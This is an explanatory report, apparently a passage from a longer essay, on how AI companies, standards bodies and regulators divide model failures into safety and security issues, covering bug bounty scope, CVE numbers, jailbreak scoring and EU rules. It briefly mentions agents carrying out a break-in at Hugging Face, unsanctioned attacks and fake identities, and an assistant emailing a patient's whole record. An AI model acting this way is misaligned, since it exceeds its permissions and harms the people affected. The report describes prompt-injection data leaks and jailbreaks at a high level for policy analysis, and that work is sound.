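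Defined this way, the new heading covers much the same cases as "control incident" in the guidance from NIST and its partner agencies. It can also be used without deciding whether the agent had goals of its own. On balance it is worth adding, because otherwise "internal vulnerability" would have to cover both attacks on a company's model and attacks by that model on somebody else. The failure of OpenAI's test environment would stay under internal vulnerability, because OpenAI could fix it, and the break-in at Hugging Face would go under the new heading.

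Vague instructions would still make some cases hard to classify. Suppose a doctor tells the hospital's assistant to "sort out this referral", and it emails the patient's entire record to a specialist who needed only one test result. The doctor wanted something sent but not the whole record, so it is hard to say whether a person directed the harmful act. The hospital could settle many such cases in advance by listing what the assistant may send without asking. Sending anything else without asking would then be unauthorized, however the doctor had phrased the request.

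## What depends on the label

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws. In a bug bounty programme, a company publishes rules about what people may test and which flaws it will pay for. AI companies have had to decide which language model failures belong in such programmes. Their decisions affect who reads a report, whether the reporter gets paid and what the reporter may tell the public.

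### What four companies accept

OpenAI runs two public bug bounty programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way to reach data without permission. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). These include injected instructions that hijack a user's agent and make it leak the user's data. Most specialists would call that a security problem, since an outsider is stealing private data. The two teams can pass reports to each other, so a reporter who picks the wrong programme loses little.

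The hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. An injection that succeeds once in ten attempts would not qualify, although an attacker who sent ten such emails would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

Google combined its rewards for abuse and security problems in AI products in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report harmful content through each product's feedback button rather than the reward program, because the button records the model version and context that the safety teams need. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but attacks that leak sensitive data or alter a victim's account are in scope. An injection that forwards a victim's email could therefore earn a reward for the data theft but not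 for the prompt injection itself.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect. An injection that steals another user's data is "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and only decides whether to investigate it. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes such content from rewards, but researchers can report it through the same website by selecting "AI derived harm".

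Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. It asks people to email reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to a separate address. It also has a Model Safety Bug Bounty Program for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request.

| What someone reports | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | Security bounty | AI reward programme | Security bounty | Security bounty |
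| An email that makes an agent leak data | Safety bounty | AI reward programme, for the leak | Security bounty | Not named in the public rules |
| A jailbreak that produces harmful text | Private programmes for some subjects | Product feedback | "AI derived harm" | Separate address or safety bounty |
| A false answer with no attacker | Case by case | Product feedback | No bounty | Separate address |

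A company can exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty without considering them harmless. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google excluded them. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so Google might never finish fixing them. The first reason bears on whether a jailbreak is a security flaw, but the other two are about how to run a bounty.

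A finding labeled safety can also pay more than one labeled security, though the researcher may be able to tell the public less. OpenAI (2026) pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, more than the usual maximum for Copilot ($30,000) or Google's AI products ($20,000). But researchers must apply to participate, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google asks only for reasonable notice before publication.

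Smaller companies often have no channel for reporting flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, 71% accepted prompt injection, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucinations. These policies also promised researchers legal protection more often than policies that didn't mention AI (67% against 18%), though larger companies may be more likely both to mention AI and to offer protection.

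Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents, where most of the harm involved unsafe content rather than the technical flaws that companies prefer people to report. This is reasonable evidence of a mismatch, but not of its size, because journalists and users supply many of the database's entries and can see an offensive answer much more easily than a covert theft.

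### Reporting the telephone number and the wrong dose

Suppose the model that recited Mrs Okafor's number in event C belonged to Microsoft, and the number came from Microsoft's own confidential training data. Microsoft would call this training data reconstruction and rate it "Important". Its award table for consumer Copilot lists up to $4,000 for an important flaw of this kind. If the number had come from a public web page, Microsoft would rate the flaw "Low" and pay nothing. Microsoft judges the flaw by what an attacker could extract and how sensitive it is, so a nurse who found the number by accident could report the same vulnerability as an outsider who had searched for it.

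At Anthropic, the report would probably go to the separate address for problems with the model's responses, so the same leak could be a rated vulnerability at one company and a model safety issue at another.

Either company might also fail to reproduce it. Brown and Jaycox describe how hard it is for staff to tell a wrong report from a behaviour that happens only once in a hundred tries. If the model recites the number once in 1,000 answers, someone who tests it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The reporter would do better to send a log of all the attempts than a screenshot of one answer.

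In event C as it actually happened, the number came from the hospital's own fine-tuning, so the hospital, not the company that supplied the original model, has to fix the problem and work out whether it must tell the patient.

The wrong dose in event D is less likely to qualify for any of the bounties. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. A wrong dose could harm somebody, but a general tendency to make mistakes has no specific remedy. Microsoft's content category for false information requires an intent to deceive, which the assistant's error lacks. Microsoft also says that inaccurate answers from the workplace version of Copilot typically earn no bounty.

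This is a sensible use of a security team's time, but it leaves the nurse with only a feedback button for reporting the problem. The hospital needs its own route for such reports, preferably to someone who can correct the drug list that day.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE number is a public identifier for a software vulnerability, so vendors, customers and researchers can know they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program, which runs the system, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Vendors such as Microsoft can assign numbers for their own products, so the vendor is usually the first to decide whether a flaw qualifies.

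The Copilot flaws EchoLeak and SearchLeak each have a vulnerability number because an attacker could use either to steal data. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed both on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install. A flaw can therefore have a number even when customers don't need to do anything. The number still gives them a record that the flaw existed, which a hospital, for example, could check against its own logs.

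The telephone number would be unlikely to get one, because the weakness is in a model that only the hospital uses and no other organisation needs to look it up. The wrong dose would not qualify, because there is nothing for an attacker to exploit. If a stranger could edit the drug list through a bug in a commercial product, that bug could get a number, but the dose still would not.

Researchers and vendors disagree about less obvious cases. HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that John Russell told Microsoft about several problems in Copilot, including a way to reveal its system prompt and a way to run commands in its sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain them. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its published rules support part of that decision, since they exclude system prompt leaks and injections that affect only the attacker.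 But OWASP counts hidden context exposure among its ten main risks, and a hospital with private details in its system prompt would be safer planning around OWASP's view.

Even among accepted vulnerabilities, the technical label can change the award. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a critical flaw in consumer Copilot labelled "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, and up to $20,000 for one labelled command injection. Spain's cybersecurity institute classified EchoLeak as command injection, so the two labels can be hard to separate. These awards did not apply to EchoLeak, which affected the workplace version. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest, which should reduce arguments about the label.

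### Measuring jailbreaks and choosing what to block

Security teams commonly rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. *Beyond CVSS*, published by the bug bounty company Intigriti, recommends CVSS for many AI security findings, but says harmful output should instead be scored by the outcome for the particular customer.

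Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high, but Log4Shell became public in December 2021 and any scanner can now find it, so the same jailbreak would score 0 today.

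The first score is essentially uplift, so Anthropic grades a jailbreak mainly by how useful it makes the model to an attacker. Microsoft grades a prompt injection by what happens to the victim. Both approaches are reasonable for their purpose, but a "critical" rating on one scale can't be compared with a "critical" rating on the other.

Labels also affect what a model will do for its users. When it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Log analysis, the task in event B, is benign. Testing a network for weaknesses is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expected to block until it had better ways to identify legitimate users. The hospital's own security team therefore could not have got help with an authorised test. Phishing that delivers malicious software is prohibited. Scams without malicious software fall outside these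 filters, though other filters cover some of them. The filter applied to the criminal's request in event A might therefore depend on whether the email carried an attachment or only asked for a password.

### The British institute's new name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

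Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect people from those who want to use AI against them. There was also a political case for the name. "AI safety" had become associated with disputes about speech, and Chris Sestito, head of the security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he feared people would come to see it as a censorship issue (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*). An institute that talks about weapons and crime may find it easier to keep its budget. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) places the period in a longer trend of British policy increasingly treating AI and cybersecurity together.

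The Center for AI Policy objected that focusing only on misuse would be like checking the pilot but not the aeroplane. A model that malfunctions while running a power grid could do enormous damage even if nobody misused it.

The institute's later work answers much of this objection. Its 2026 findings on unsanctioned attacks and fake identities were about how agents behaved, not about malicious users. The objection is stronger for ordinary errors and bias. For example, the announced remit includes little about how often models state wrong doses, or whether they do so more often for some groups of patients.

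Sestito doubted that the new names would change much, because he thought existing policy had been largely ineffective. But he also warned against rigid definitions, since a problem that looks like biased or offensive content can quickly become something else. For example, a model trained to avoid offensive language may also have to refuse to reveal nuclear secrets, and the same jailbreak could defeat both protections.

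### The dispute between the two professions

*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, October 2026) describes a clash between the two communities over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* says that an earlier wave of alarm about AI led to an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, partly for fear of losing control of AI systems. Many cybersecurity specialists had for years been more worried about the security of the laboratories and their models, and about the use of AI in attack and defence. Claude Mythos revived all of these concerns in the spring of 2026.

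The two communities also disagreed about whether the break-in at Hugging Face was mainly a failure of alignment or of basic precautions. The answer affects spending, because alignment is improved through research on training, and precautions through work on permissions and monitoring. It also affects what counts as proof that a system is safe. A security specialist might accept the hospital's email assistant after testers failed to make it send letters outside the hospital. A safety researcher would also ask what the assistant would do if the restriction on sending letters failed.

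The hospital should start with the first question because it can test that now. But a good result would provide little evidence about a more capable assistant with wider permissions, which the hospital will probably want to buy. It would then also need the developer's evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Liability and research money

Labels may also affect who pays for harm. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law. The first has no guardrails, and a court could find it liable when its model fails and causes harm. The second follows best practice, but a user defeats its guardrails and uses the model to hurt someone. A court might then decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

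The second company can also argue that it is hard to show it fell short, because nobody has settled what good protection against such attacks looks like. If courts accept this argument, developers will have an incentive to describe failures as attacks and less reason to strengthen a guardrail once it meets the usual standard. The argument wouldn't help much in event A if the criminal asked for an ordinary-looking email, because the criminal would not have defeated any guardrail. Qi and colleagues called this area of law murky in 2024, so their comparison is a better guide to the arguments than to the likely verdict.

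Research funding can depend on the label. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme explicitly excluded work on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". A researcher studying how nurses accidentally receive data that a model has memorized could have argued for a grant from that programme. A researcher studying how outsiders extract the same data would have run into the exclusion, even if both planned to test the same fix. A programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded defences against attacks on AI, but it was about attacks that deceive AI systems, so it might not have suited the second researcher either.

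NIST's risk-management framework for AI also separates safety from security. It recommends methods from fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. A hospital that followed it would consult different experts about the wrong dose and the stolen letters, which is probably right.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Robustness covers errors and faults, while cybersecurity covers attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves, such as by poisoning its training data. If the hospital's assistant counted as high-risk, its provider would have to deal with both a dose the assistant got wrong on its own and a dose an outsider had altered, whichever profession each problem belonged to.

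Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its "Safety and Security" chapter covers the most advanced models. In that chapter, safety measures concern what the model does and include making it resist jailbreaks, while security measures protect the model itself from theft and unauthorised access. A jailbreak is therefore a safety matter under the Code, although Qi and colleagues would call a broken guardrail a security failure.

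The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend mostly on the harm that occurred. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. If a patient died because a model gave the wrong dose, the developer would have ten days to report it, whether the cause was an error or an attack. This is a good arrangement because a developer often learns of a death long before it learns the cause. Only the five-day deadline requires the developer to decide early whether there was a breach.

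### Whether sharp labels prevent gaps or create them

Lin and colleagues argue that separate labels let governments write better rules. Safety rules could require tests before release, and security rules could set cybersecurity standards and require incident response plans. The history of American cybersecurity rules for medical devices supports this argument.

However, people can use a label to reject work. The science foundation's exclusion did this, and bounty rules do it when no other channel accepts the report. Qi and colleagues describe a subtler problem. A team that cares only about attackers may reject a protection that is easy to add, such as the hospital's limit on doses, because a determined person can get around it. If the team cares only about accidents, it may never test whether a stranger can switch the protection off.

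The evidence supports using precise labels to set requirements and broad ones to receive reports. A requirement has to be specific enough to test, but people who report a problem often can't know whether an attacker was involved, and they shouldn't have to guess. OpenAI passes reports between its teams, which handles this fairly well provided that one team has to accept each report. The hospital could do the same by setting up a single address for every problem with its assistant and naming a person who must find an owner for each problem within a day.
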